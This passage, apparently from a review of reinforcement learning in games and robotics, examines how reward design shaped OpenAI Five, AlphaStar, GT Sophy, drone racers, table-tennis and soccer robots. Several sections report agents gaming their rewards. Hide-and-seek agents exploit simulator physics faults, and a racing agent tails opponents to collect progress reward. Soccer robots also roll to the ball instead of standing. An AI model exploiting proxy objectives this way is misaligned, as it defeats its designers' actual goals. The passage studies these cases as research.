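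While fixing a bug, a member of the OpenAI team found that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero made it win about 55 per cent of its games against the unaltered version. The altered network earned about the same shaped reward, which Berner and colleagues think is why training had not found the improvement. The gap was small, but it shows that maximising the table's rewards was not quite the same as winning, even for a very strong player.

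They also trained a program with no reward except the result, which required a different discount factor. The comparison run with shaping used γ = 0.9993, which reduces a win 45 minutes away to less than a millionth of its full value, so early moves depend almost entirely on the shaped rewards. The win-only program used γ = 0.99996, which preserves nearly half the value of the same win.

The win-only program reached 155 on OpenAI's internal rating scale, where a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80 per cent of games. A hand-written program that could beat beginners scored about 100, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG scored 254. The win-only program learned much more slowly than the one with shaping. It coordinated fights well late in a game but played less effectively early on, as expected when the only reward comes at the end. The experiment shows that shaping saved a great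 deal of training, but it was too small to show where the win-only program would have stopped improving.

### AlphaStar and human openings

DeepMind's program AlphaStar learned StarCraft II, a game in which two players gather resources, build bases and command armies that can grow to hundreds of units. Each player picks one of three races, which have different units. AlphaStar's main reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting.

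The network learned from many human games before it trained on that reward. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes a method that combines human games with games between programs. The network first learned to imitate players from nearly a million recorded games. According to the survey *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), DeepMind then refined it on games by stronger players, which raised its win rate against the game's built-in elite opponent by 9 percentage points.

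Human games also influenced the reinforcement learning that followed. A *build order* is the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units. According to *Minimax Exploiter* (2023), the network received as input the first 20 items of a build order from a human game. It earned more reward the fewer insertions, deletions and replacements were needed to turn its own sequence into the human one. A penalty also discouraged it from straying too far from the imitation network's moves.

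The extra reward addresses an exploration problem. An unusual opening may need dozens of correct decisions before it gives an advantage, and a program that plays it badly at first will lose and stop trying it. Rewarding the program for following the opening keeps it playing that opening long enough to learn how to win with it. But the reward is for following a human opening rather than for winning, and it is not potential-based, so it could in principle favour an opening that loses.

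*AI and Wargaming* (2020) notes that AlphaStar reached its highest level only when training began from human demonstrations. AlphaStar's success is therefore weak evidence that a win-or-loss reward is enough for StarCraft.

### The league

DeepMind (2019) compared StarCraft to rock-paper-scissors because no single strategy is best. A program that trains only against its latest self can cycle, learning to beat one strategy while forgetting how to beat another. AlphaStar instead trained in a *league* of programs with different roles.

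The three *main agents*, one for each race, trained against themselves and past members of the league, and they played difficult opponents more often. If opponents are weighted by the square of the agent's chance of losing, an agent plays an opponent it beats half the time 25 times as often as one it beats 90 per cent of the time. Three *main exploiters* trained to beat the main agents, and six *league exploiters* trained to find weaknesses in the league as a whole. DeepMind reset the exploiters periodically so that they would find new weaknesses. Over 44 days the league produced almost 900 different players.

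An exploiter trained on the same reward as a main agent can learn to play very differently. For example, an early attack that most opponents could stop earns a main agent little reward, but it earns an exploiter full reward if the current main agents cannot stop it. The main agents then have to learn a defence. Wang and colleagues' adversaries, which beat KataGo at Go, worked in much the same way, except that KataGo did not train against them.

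An earlier version of the AlphaStar league did vary the reward itself. Irpan (2019), in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, reported that each agent had a slightly different reward function. He reported that some agents earned extra for beating particular rivals, and that another's reward encouraged it to build disruptors, a unit that fires a slow explosive charge.

### The dispute over action speed

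In January 2019, as Packt Hub reported, AlphaStar defeated two professional players, TLO and MaNa. DeepMind said that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than its opponents. Critics replied that this average hid bursts of well over 1,000 a minute during battles, when speed matters most. AlphaStar's actions were also precise, whereas many of a professional's are redundant clicks. It could see everything visible to its units at once, without moving a camera around the map.

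A reward for winning does not favor clever strategy over inhumanly precise control. DeepMind wanted to study strategy, so it restricted the program's controls instead of changing the reward. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (October 2019) presented the later version, which saw the game through a camera view and could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. This limit prevents long bursts of rapid actions, though the program still doesn't misclick or get tired.

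Under these rules, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league of the online rankings, with all three races. It ranked above 99.8 per cent of officially ranked players in the full game, with no units or maps removed. This result covers many more opponents than the January matches, but it falls short of superhuman play because the best human players are also in the remaining 0.2 per cent.

### Internal rewards in Quake III

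*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, 2018) describes a way to avoid setting a reward table by hand. The agents played a version of Quake III in which two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and players can tag opponents to send them back to the start. The agents received only the screen image and the game's points as input, and their true objective was to win.

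DeepMind trained a population of agents, each with its own *internal reward*:

internal reward = w₁ × (flags captured) + w₂ × (opponents tagged) + …

Each agent learned by ordinary reinforcement learning to collect its internal reward. A slower evolutionary process changed the reward weights. Agents that lost too many matches copied the networks and reward weights of more successful ones, with small random changes.

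Suppose one agent's reward weights are 1 for capturing a flag and 0.1 for tagging an opponent, while another's are the reverse. The second may earn plenty of internal reward by chasing opponents, but it will lose matches and eventually copy the first. A bad proxy objective therefore lasts only until it makes an agent lose matches. In Dota 2, by contrast, the researchers had to notice problems such as the crowded lane themselves.

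In a tournament with human players, the agents had a higher win rate than strong humans, both as teammates and as opponents. People still supplied part of the reward by choosing the events that could earn it. There were about 12 such events, including grabbing, capturing and retrieving a flag, according to *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play* (Kliem and Dasgupta, 2023).

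Kliem and Dasgupta studied shaping in a simulated capture-the-flag game for marine robots and argued that it can also encode goals missing from the rules, such as saving energy. Shaping based on a true potential function could not do this, so a designer who wants a robot to save energy even if it scores fewer points has to change the objective.

### Hide-and-seek and the physics engine

OpenAI used a far simpler reward in a game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put hiders and seekers in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders first had some time to prepare. After that, at each step, every hider earned 1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. Neither side earned anything for touching or moving an object.

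Baker and colleagues found six phases of play, each of which pressured the other side to adapt. At first the seekers chased the hiders. Then the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place before the seekers could use them.

In the next phase, the seekers exploited the physics simulation. An agent moved by applying a force to itself and could grip a box while standing on it, so a seeker could ride a box across the floor to the hiders' shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box in place during their preparation time.

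Hiders also exploited faults in the contact physics to force ramps out of the play area, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In some early experiments, hiders picked up a box and ran away forever. This behaviour did not rely on a physics fault, and the researchers stopped it by penalising agents for leaving the play area.

Competition dealt with one exploit the designers had not foreseen, because the hiders gained by stopping the box riders. The boat in CoastRunners had no such opponent. But competition helps only if the other side can respond, and seekers had no response to a hider who could run indefinitely. Competition also trains each side to cope with the simulator as it is, faults included, so a strategy that depends on riding boxes would be useless under ordinary physics.

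### A superhuman player of Generals.io

Generals.io is a browser game with simpler rules than StarCraft. Two players start on a grid with one base each, called a general, and the first to capture the other's general wins. Each turn lasts half a second, during which a player can move one group of units to a neighbouring square. Territory and castles produce more units. A player sees only the squares next to their own, but a public scoreboard shows the size of both armies and territories.

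Straka and Schmid trained an earlier agent, described in *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025). The agent imitated human games, improved through self-play against a pool of its past versions and received potential-based shaping rewards. It reached the top 25 on the public rankings and beat a version trained without shaping in 71.9 per cent of games, an advantage of about 160 Elo points. The unshaped version had settled on an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit.

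Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used none of this help. Their new agent started from random play, trained only against its current self and received a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, without discounting. Its training games averaged about 730 turns. It trained for seven days on four graphics processors (GPUs), with a simulator that could run over 40 million turns a second on one GPU.

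The reward alone was still not enough at the start of training, because a random player almost never captures a distant general. Straka and colleagues therefore first placed the two generals only two to six squares apart and widened the gap in stages, moving on once the agent won at least 60 per cent of its games against a random player. This method uses knowledge of the game to choose the starting positions but leaves the reward unchanged.

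Over two months on the public rankings, the agent finished first in all ten weekly tables and won 82.5 per cent of 1,147 rated games. Against people rated 100 or more, the strongest group, it won 69.6 per cent. It won 189 of 256 games against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, and 32 of 50 against another top player, shimatetsu. The rules allow one move per turn, so the agent could not win by making more moves than a person, although it always moved without delay.

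Straka and colleagues also recalculated everyone's Elo ratings from 173,776 games, and the agent led by about 150 points. The chance that someone else was at least as strong was 25 per cent when the ratings gave heavy weight to each player's last few games, but below 5 per cent under most other settings. Together with the long head-to-head records, these results are good evidence that the agent is superhuman. A program trained solely to beat it, like the adversaries trained against KataGo, might still find weaknesses that people have not.

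### Shaping as a substitute for computing power

To measure what they had given up, Straka and colleagues trained four smaller agents with shaping and four without. The potential compared the two players' armies, a and a′, and their territories, l and l′:

Φ = 0.3 × clip(log(a/a′) / log 1.6) + 0.3 × clip(log(l/l′) / log 1.3)

"Clip" limits a value to between −1 and 1. If an agent has 130 units to its opponent's 100 and 55 squares to its opponent's 50, the potential is 0.17 + 0.11 = 0.28. An agent that reaches this position from an even one has received 0.28 in shaping rewards, which it loses if its lead disappears. The potential is zero at the start, when the players are level, and zero once the game is over, so the total return is still exactly 1 or −1.

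The potential is only a rough measure of who is winning. Suppose both players have 100 units and one loses 45 of them capturing a castle. The army term falls to its minimum and that player immediately receives a penalty of 0.3, although the castle may win the game later by producing more units. By the theorem, the capture is still the right move if it was right without shaping, but the agent has to learn to accept the penalty.

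The agents with shaping were slightly behind for the first 1,500 rounds of training and then pulled ahead:

| Training time on one GPU | Average Elo lead with shaping |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | about 150 |
| 48 hours | about 90 |

By 48 hours, the best agent trained without shaping was stronger than two of the four agents trained with it. One would expect this if the potential mainly saves training time, as a good first guess at the value function does. A team with little computing power therefore has more to gain from a good potential than one with a lot. This fits the earlier Generals.io agent, for which Straka and Schmid chose shaping partly to save computing.

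The individual runs behind these averages differed widely, however. Straka and colleagues paired the agents by their random starting conditions. After 48 hours, two pairs were almost exactly level, and in the other two the agent with shaping still led by 152 and 219 points. Four pairs are too few to tell whether the remaining gaps would have closed. The theorem doesn't guarantee that they would, since a neural network may never reach the best policy.

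The final agent trained on roughly ten times as many turns as these smaller ones, with a larger network and larger boards. Straka and colleagues suggest that the advantage of shaping would shrink further at that scale, but they did not train the final agent both with and without it. The agent's success shows that superhuman play at Generals.io does not require shaping, though with shaping it might have reached the same strength in three days or become stronger in seven. The final agent won 22 of 23 games against its predecessor, but the two also differed in network, training method and computing power, so this result does not isolate the effect of shaping.

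The result also doesn't show that OpenAI could have left out its reward table. A game of Dota 2 involves nearly 30 times as many decisions as one of these Generals.io games, and the one published run with a win-only reward was small. Even for Generals.io, a fair test would take a lot of computing time. The final agent took 672 GPU-hours to train, and researchers would need to train several agents with each reward because the smaller runs varied so much.

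## Racing cars, drones and table tennis from 2021 on

A computer can simulate Generals.io far faster than people play it. Racing and table tennis are harder to practise, because the racing game Gran Turismo runs only in real time and a drone or a robot arm can break. Even so, reinforcement learning with no reward for winning has produced a racing program that beats top players, a drone that has outraced champion pilots and a table-tennis robot that has beaten professionals.

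### Gran Turismo Sophy's reward

Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, describe GT Sophy, a Sony AI program that plays Gran Turismo Sport on the PlayStation 4. Ten times a second, it chose how far to steer and how hard to accelerate or brake. Its input included a map of the track and the exact positions and speeds of nearby cars. The researchers tuned its reward by hand as a weighted sum of these terms:

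| Term | Reward or penalty at each step |
|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the centre line, or nothing while off the course |
| Leaving the course | Penalty: time off the course × speed squared |
| Wall contact | Penalty: time touching the wall × speed squared |
| Tyre slip | Penalty when tyres slide in a direction they are not pointing |
| Passing | Metres gained on each nearby opponent, negative for metres lost |
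| Any collision | Fixed penalty, whoever was at fault |
| Rear-end collision | Penalty for hitting a car in front, which grows with the square of the difference in speed |
| Unsporting collision | Extra fixed penalty |

The weights differed between the three tracks. Sarthe, the fastest, had a milder off-course penalty and no tyre-slip penalty. It was also the only track with the penalty for unsporting collisions.

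A full lap earns the same total progress reward however long it takes. Later rewards are discounted, so the agent still gains by covering the same distance sooner. When the researchers removed the penalty for leaving the course, the agent's laps became slower as well as less clean.

When rewarded only for progress, the agent learned to follow a fast opponent at a safe distance, collecting progress without risking a crash. Adding a passing term fixed this. The term applies from 40 metres behind an opponent to 20 metres in front, so a complete overtake adds 60 to the reward before weighting, and losing the place again subtracts 60. Two cars that keep swapping places therefore gain nothing from the term, whereas the boat in CoastRunners gained reward by circling.

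A reward for the finishing position would have arrived too late to guide most decisions. GT Sophy's discount factor was 0.9896 per tenth of a second, so a reward ten seconds away counts for 35 per cent of its full value and one a minute away for 0.2 per cent, while a race at Sarthe lasts more than 20 minutes. The chosen reward also had strategic drawbacks. GT Sophy overtook at the first opportunity on a straight, even when that left the opponent enough room to pass it back. It also fought to pass cars that were about to slow down for a penalty, where a human driver might have waited. Both habits fit a reward that gives credit for passing now and heavily discounts what happens later.

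### Why the finishing order could not teach fair driving

In serious races, human stewards review collisions, and a driver they penalise must slow to 100 km/h in certain zones. They allow some contact, depending on the circumstances and the effect on the other car. In training, GT Sophy received only a signal from the game that two cars had touched. An agent rewarded for its finishing position could therefore have gained places by pushing opponents off the road, without a steward to penalise it. Using stewards during training was hardly possible, since learning to drive alone on one track already took more than 45,000 hours of driving.

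Wurman and colleagues first tried to write rules that assigned blame for each collision. As the rules became more precise, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive. The researchers therefore penalised every collision, regardless of fault. At Sarthe, simply raising this penalty made the agent very timid, so they added a separate penalty that applied only when the agent ran into the back or side of a car on a straight, or was in a collision on a curve, unless an opponent had hit it from behind on the curve.

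Fair driving also depends on the opponents a driver has learned to expect. A human may brake slightly earlier for a corner than GT Sophy would, and an agent that has raced only copies of itself will run into the back of the human's car. Unlike in Go, where a player's mistake helps the opponent, a mistake in racing can get the opponent penalized. The researchers therefore mixed older agents and the game's slower built-in drivers into training. Agents that trained only against the built-in drivers became too aggressive, while those that trained against aggressive opponents became less competitive.

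People made the final judgement on which GT Sophy policy to use. The researchers saved thousands of policies, filtered them with automatic tests and had a committee choose the candidates that seemed fast and well behaved. Test drivers then raced against the finalists. GT Sophy's sportsmanship came partly from its reward and partly from this selection, which covered behaviour the reward did not capture.

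### From the July loss to the October win

On 2 July 2021, three leading drivers tried to beat GT Sophy's lap times:

| Track | Driver | Driver's best lap (seconds) | GT Sophy's lap (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | Emily Jones | 107.964 | 106.417 |
| Maggiore | Valerio Gallo | 114.466 | 114.249 |
| Sarthe | Igor Fraga | 194.888 | 193.080 |

All three lost, although they could watch a "ghost" of GT Sophy's car as they drove. Gallo later improved to 114.181 seconds at Maggiore, faster than the lap that had beaten him. On the other two tracks, every one of 100 laps by GT Sophy beat the best recorded human lap. GT Sophy normally responded in under 30 milliseconds, but fast reactions don't explain these results, because versions retrained with delays of up to 250 milliseconds still set superhuman times at Maggiore.

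The team races were closer. Four GT Sophy cars raced four of the world's best players on each track. Scoring ran from 10 points for first place to 1 for eighth, with double points at Sarthe. The humans won 86–70 in July. GT Sophy won the rematch on 21 October by 104–52, taking first and second place in all three races.

Between the two events, the researchers improved the training scenarios and the mix of opponents, enlarged the network and made small changes to the inputs and the reward. They did not test how much each change contributed to the win, so it would be wrong to credit the reward. The October score also reflects the starting order, which depended on qualifying times. GT Sophy's cars started first, third, fifth and seventh, and would have won 88–68 if no car had changed places. They scored 16 points more than that. At Sarthe they received two penalties for excessive contact and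 the humans received one, so the etiquette problem was not fully solved.

### Swift and the gap between simulator and reality

GT Sophy raced in the same simulator it had trained in. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, had to transfer a policy from a simulator to a real aircraft. Their drone, Swift, raced through seven square gates on a 75-metre lap, using only its own camera and motion sensors. Its reward at each step was

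r = progress + view + smoothness − crash

The progress term rewards the drone for getting closer to the centre of the next gate. The view term rewards pointing the camera at that gate, because the drone works out its position more accurately when it can see a gate. The smoothness term discourages sudden commands. Hitting a gate or the ground subtracts 5 from the reward and ends the episode.

The first policy took 50 minutes to train, in a simulator that modelled even the drop in battery voltage. The simulator still differed slightly from reality. Air does not push on a drone exactly as the equations predict, and at high speed the camera image blurs, so the drone misjudges its position. To measure these errors, the researchers flew the drone around the real track for about 50 seconds while an external motion-capture system recorded its true position. They fitted one statistical model to the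 errors in perception and another to the errors in acceleration, added both to the simulator, and trained the policy further. A second round made almost no difference.

Swift also gave its value network more accurate data than its policy during training, a common technique in this field. The value network received the drone's exact position from the simulator, while the policy received the noisy estimate it would have in flight. This is possible because the value network is used only in training and doesn't have to run on the drone.

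Three champion pilots practised on the track for a week and then raced Swift over three laps:

| Pilot | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |

Swift won 15 of 25 races against human pilots, which is weak evidence that it was the better racer, since a racer equal to its opponents would win at least that many about 21 per cent of the time. The evidence that it was faster is stronger. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than any pilot's, and its lap times were lower on average and more consistent. It also had a latency of 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, although the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often.

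Of Swift's ten losses, four came from hitting a gate, four from colliding with the other drone, which its policy could not detect, and only two from being slower. The reward was for fast, safe flying on an empty track, so Swift took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind, whereas human pilots slow down when they have a clear lead.

Swift had also trained for one track under one set of conditions. It could fail if the lighting changed how the course looked. It had no training in recovering from a crash, whereas human pilots often carry on if the drone can still fly.

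### A better optimiser or a better objective?

Engineers traditionally fly racing drones with *optimal control*, which calculates the best commands from an explicit mathematical model of the vehicle. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, asked why reinforcement learning does better. They compared three methods:

- Trajectory tracking plans the fastest possible flight in advance, with a position for every moment, and then penalises deviations from the plan.
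- Contouring control also plans a path, but maximises progress along it and chooses the timing in flight.
- Reinforcement learning maximises progress towards the centre of the next gate, with a small penalty for fast rotation, a penalty of 10 for a collision and a reward of 10 for finishing.

They tested each controller in the simple simulator it was designed for, in a more realistic simulator and on a real drone. The table gives the average lap time and the share of successful flights.

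| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Optimal control was fastest with an accurate model but failed with an inaccurate one, because the fastest plan uses all the available thrust and leaves none for corrections.

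Song and colleagues then separated the effect of the method from that of the objective. They trained a reinforcement learner on the trajectory-tracking objective. It followed the planned trajectory less closely than optimal control did, and both failed in the realistic simulator. When they gave the same learning algorithm the gate-progress objective, the resulting policy passed every gate in that simulator. They concluded that reinforcement learning outperforms optimal control because it optimises a better objective, not because it is better at optimisation.

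The experiment supports part of this conclusion. With the same algorithm, one objective led to failure and the other to success. The researchers left out random variation of the simulator in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. But standard optimal control cannot handle the gate-progress objective, so nobody could compare the two methods on it. Being able to use that objective is itself an advantage of reinforcement learning.

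The experiment also does not show what made the objective better. Song and colleagues stress that it expresses the task directly, but they also describe all three objectives as proxies for the shortest time. Gate progress rewards flying towards the centre of a gate, and the policy trained on it kept further from the edges. That policy may have coped with errors because its proxy favours a safety margin, whereas the tracking objective was based on a plan with almost no margin. In earlier work, a plan that used less thrust had achieved a 100 per cent success rate on a real drone, with a slower lap of 6.12 seconds.

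Evidence from cars also complicates the explanation. *Race to Recovery* (2026) points out that the first Gran Turismo agent with superhuman lap times, a predecessor of GT Sophy, learned from a reward for progress along the centre line and a penalty for hitting walls. This is essentially the objective of contouring control, optimised without a planner. If so, reinforcement learning can succeed with an objective that optimal control already had, and the planner may limit optimal control more than the objective does. But the comparison comes from a review of earlier work, not a controlled test.

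A good objective was not enough either. Kaufmann and colleagues took an earlier gate-progress policy that had been trained in an idealised simulator and tested it under more realistic conditions. It could not complete a lap when the dynamics or the observations changed. Swift, which used measured error models, succeeded in every setting.

A policy that Song and colleagues trained for ten minutes also recorded faster laps than the three pilots who raced Swift. Those were time trials, and a motion-capture system gave the drone almost perfect position data. The result shows superhuman control of a drone, but it doesn't show that the drone could race as well with only the information the pilots had.

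### Human pilots in Abu Dhabi

The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) removed that advantage. At its drone championship in April 2025, teams could use only onboard sensors on an indoor track with 11 gates. *MonoRace* (2026) describes the winner, a single-camera drone from Delft University of Technology. It set the fastest time among the autonomous drones over two laps, then won a knockout event that included human pilots. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) called this the first time an autonomous drone had beaten human champions in an international competition. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI drone beats human champions for the first time at Abu Dhabi* (2025), the drone's neural network sent commands directly to the motors. Swift's policy set only thrust and rotation rates, which a conventional controller translated into motor commands.

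*Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a rival drone that still used a separate planning module and reached the podium in several events. The Delft drone finished only third when four autonomous drones flew at once, because it had no means of avoiding collisions. Swift had also lacked this ability two years earlier.

A human pilot won the next championship, in January 2026. TII Racing, the team of an Abu Dhabi research institute, had the fastest autonomous lap, at 12.03 seconds, according to DroneLife's *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance* (2026). But Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, reports that the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat the team's drone in a best-of-nine final after the drone made a mistake. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a drone that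 outperformed professional pilots when it used external instruments around the track, but was only competitive with a champion without them. Autonomous drones can therefore beat the best pilots in individual races, but these results do not show that they are reliably superhuman when racing with onboard sensors.

### From amateur to professional table tennis

Google DeepMind's table tennis robot, first presented in 2024, used a higher-level policy to choose among a collection of learned skills. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio et al., 2025) reports that the robot, which did not serve, won 13 of 29 matches. It beat every beginner and 55 per cent of intermediate players, but lost to all the most advanced ones.

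Sony AI's robot, Ace, played a much fuller version of the game. *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026) describes an arm with eight joints that can slide around its end of the court. Nine cameras track the ball, and three further camera systems measure its spin. During a rally, a learned policy chooses a movement every 32 milliseconds, and conventional software checks that the movement will not make the arm hit the table or the robot itself.

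Dürr and colleagues trained Ace in simulation on one shot at a time. They could not reward it for winning because they had no adequate model of how a human would respond to its shots. If the racket misses the ball, a closer miss earns a larger reward. If the robot hits the ball but fails to return it, the reward depends on how close the ball came to the table. A successful return earns more for qualities such as speed, spin or landing near a chosen spot. Since an episode contains only one shot, the robot cannot collect the same partial reward repeatedly.

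The researchers trained several policies with different mixtures of these rewards, for instance for top spin or back spin, and the software sampled from these policies during a match. No learned policy planned a sequence of shots to win a point. An evolutionary search, not reinforcement learning, generated the serves in simulation, and expert players picked out the difficult ones.

In April 2025, Ace played five elite amateurs and two professionals from the Japanese league, none of whom had played it before.

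| Opponents | Format | Matches won | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five elite players | Best of three | 3 of 5 | 7 of 13 |
| Two professionals | Best of five | 0 of 2 | 1 of 7 |

Earlier competitive robots had needed concessions such as modified rackets, special serving rules or a smaller playing area. Licensed umpires officiated these matches under the international rules, except that the first player to reach 11 points won the game, even without a two-point lead. Five of the 20 games ended 11–10, and Ace won two of them, so the exception could have changed some results but did not consistently help the robot.

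Ace won by getting the ball back consistently, a style that matched its training. Its winning shots were much like its other returns, while the humans won points with shots that were faster and had more spin than their average. Ace even returned balls that had clipped the net, which are hard to simulate. Its total latency was about 20 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for elite players, so it also had far more time to respond.

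Later versions of Ace improved quickly. Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players* (2026) reports that it won one of two matches against professionals in December 2025 and three in March 2026. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists wins over seven ranked professionals between February and April, including Miyuu Kihara, then ranked 26th in the world. These wins under official rules are good evidence of professional strength, but they were reported by the company that built the robot, and a list of wins does not give a win rate. To be called superhuman, Ace would need to beat the top-ranked players after they have had time to study it.

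## Soccer-playing robots trained by deep reinforcement learning, 2019 to 2026

Sony's table-tennis robot trained on one shot at a time. Soccer is hard to divide this way, because a goal may follow half a minute of running and positioning by several players. RoboCup, the competition that Andre and Teller's evolved team entered in 1998, aims to produce a team of fully autonomous robots that can beat the human World Cup champions by 2050. Its founders set this goal in 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov, because they wanted a challenge that required a physical robot as well as a program.

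Rewarding only the result was enough for chess and Go, but it teaches an untrained robot very little, because the robot falls over within seconds and almost never scores. As in Dota 2, a reward shared by the team also goes to players who had no part in the goal. Unlike a chess program, a robot can also break its own gears while playing well, and the score doesn't reflect the damage.

### Simulated teams of two

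DeepMind began in 2019 with simulated players whose bodies had only three degrees of freedom. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) replaced them with humanoids that had 56 joints. Each player set a target position for every joint every 30 milliseconds, or 1,500 times in a 45-second match. The true objective was to win, but the players learned in three stages before anyone judged them on winning.

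The players first learned to move by imitating people. The researchers cut about an hour and three quarters of motion-capture recordings of people acting out football scenes into clips of 4 to 8 seconds and trained a separate policy to copy each clip. They then trained a single network to reproduce all these movements. It converts 60 numbers, which the researchers call a motor intention, into joint commands. From then on, the players chose motor intentions instead of joint positions. This made exploration far more productive, because a random motor intention is likely to produce a human-like movement, while random commands to 56 separate joints are not.

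The players then practised four drills, each with its own reward: following a moving target, dribbling the ball alongside a moving target, scoring within three touches, and kicking the ball to a distant spot within a few seconds. The researchers turned the best policy for each drill into a more general one that did not receive the drill's target as input. The new dribbling policy, for example, tended to dribble without heading anywhere in particular.

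In the last stage, populations of 16 players learned the full game, two against two. Each player maximised

shaped return − λ × D

where D measures how far its choices are from a mixture of the four drill policies and λ sets the size of the penalty. The mixture is important. If all four drills have equal weight, a player that acts exactly like the dribbling policy has a D of at most ln 4, or about 1.39, however different shooting would look at that moment. A penalty that added up the distances from all four policies would punish a player for not shooting while it dribbled.

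The shaped return included rewards for goals, running towards the ball and moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. Liu and colleagues made the last two short-sighted so that they were easy to learn from, and neither directly encouraged teamwork. As in DeepMind's Quake III experiments, an evolutionary process used match results to adjust the weight of each reward. It also adjusted each reward's discount factor.

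Teamwork worsened over the first day of training, then improved. After six hours, players recovered from 80 per cent of their falls, but over that first day both teammates increasingly crowded around the ball. By the end of training, exactly one of the two was within two metres of the ball in over 85 per cent of time steps. About 6 per cent of touches were passes, and some 40 per cent of those passes travelled more than 10 metres. In a test where kicking towards a waiting teammate should have been a good idea, players did so less than half the time early in training and 60 per cent of the time by the end, a fairly modest preference.

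The players received no reward for passing or finding space, so these habits probably developed because they helped win matches. But they took six weeks of training, equivalent to about 76 years of play, and came after the players had learned movement from people and skills from drills. The game was also simpler than real soccer. It had no fouls, the ball bounced off the edge of the pitch, and the players received the exact position of the ball and never tired.

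Nobody knows how these players compare with people. Liu and colleagues could not arrange matches against humans because a person has no practical way to control 56 joints, so they calculated Elo ratings from games against 13 fixed programs instead.

### One against one on real robots

Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a soccer-playing policy in simulation and ran it on real Robotis OP3 robots, which are low-cost humanoids 51 centimetres tall with 20 motorised joints. Two robots played on a pitch 5 metres by 4 metres, and a motion-capture system supplied each with the positions of the players and the ball. To prepare the policy for real hardware, the researchers varied friction, delays and the robot's mass during training and applied random pushes to the robot.

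Training began with two separate policies. One learned to get up, guided by poses from the robot's pre-programmed routine. The other learned to score against an untrained opponent, which fell over almost at once. A new policy then learned the whole game. Training initially encouraged this player to imitate the get-up policy when it was on the ground and the scoring policy when it was standing. The encouragement to imitate each policy stopped once the player's expected return passed a set threshold, so the final player could improve on both skills.

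The agent trained against earlier copies of itself, drawn mainly from the first quarter of the saved versions so that its opponents improved slowly. When the researchers drew from all saved versions, training became unstable. Self-play produced slightly better results than training directly against the six opponents used in the evaluation.

The reward for the full game had eight terms:

| Term | Weight | Purpose |
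|---|---|---|
| Scoring a goal | 1,000 | Expresses the aim of the game |
| Conceding a goal | −1,000 | Makes defending worthwhile |
| Forward speed | 0.1 | Gets a beginner to walk |
| Speed towards the ball | 0.05 | Brings a beginner to the ball |
| Upright posture | 0.02 | Prevents a forward lean that made real robots fall |
| Torque at the knees | −0.01 | Prevents gaits and kicks that break the gears |
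| Being on the ground, out of bounds or in the goal area | −0.5 | Encourages the robot to get up quickly and stay in play |
| Moving towards an opponent within a metre | Up to −1 | Discourages fouls |

A goal is rewarded once, whereas most of the other terms apply 40 times a second, so the weights are less lopsided than they look. Discounting also reduces the value of a distant goal. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a goal ten seconds away is worth 1,000 × 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 18. Running forward at half a metre a second earns 0.05 per step, which adds up to 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5 if the robot never stops. The robot therefore does better to go for a goal that it can score within ten seconds, but a goal fifteen seconds away is worth only 2.4, less than the reward for running.

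The reward for forward speed is not potential-based, so a robot could collect it by running in circles like the simulated bicycle. The risk was small on this pitch, since the trained robot could run from one end to the other in about nine seconds and a goal was rarely far off. On a full-sized field, the same weights and discount factor might produce a robot that runs around aimlessly. But when the researchers removed the forward-speed reward, the robot did not learn the scoring skill at all.

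### Rolling, standing still and breaking knees

The two separate skills mattered as much as the reward. When Haarnoja and colleagues trained players without these skills and rewarded them only for goals scored and conceded, the players never learned to get up. They rolled to the ball and knocked it into the goal with a leg. Other players trained without the skills received the full reward, including its penalty for being on the ground. They learned to get up but then stood still, despite the rewards for walking and approaching the ball.

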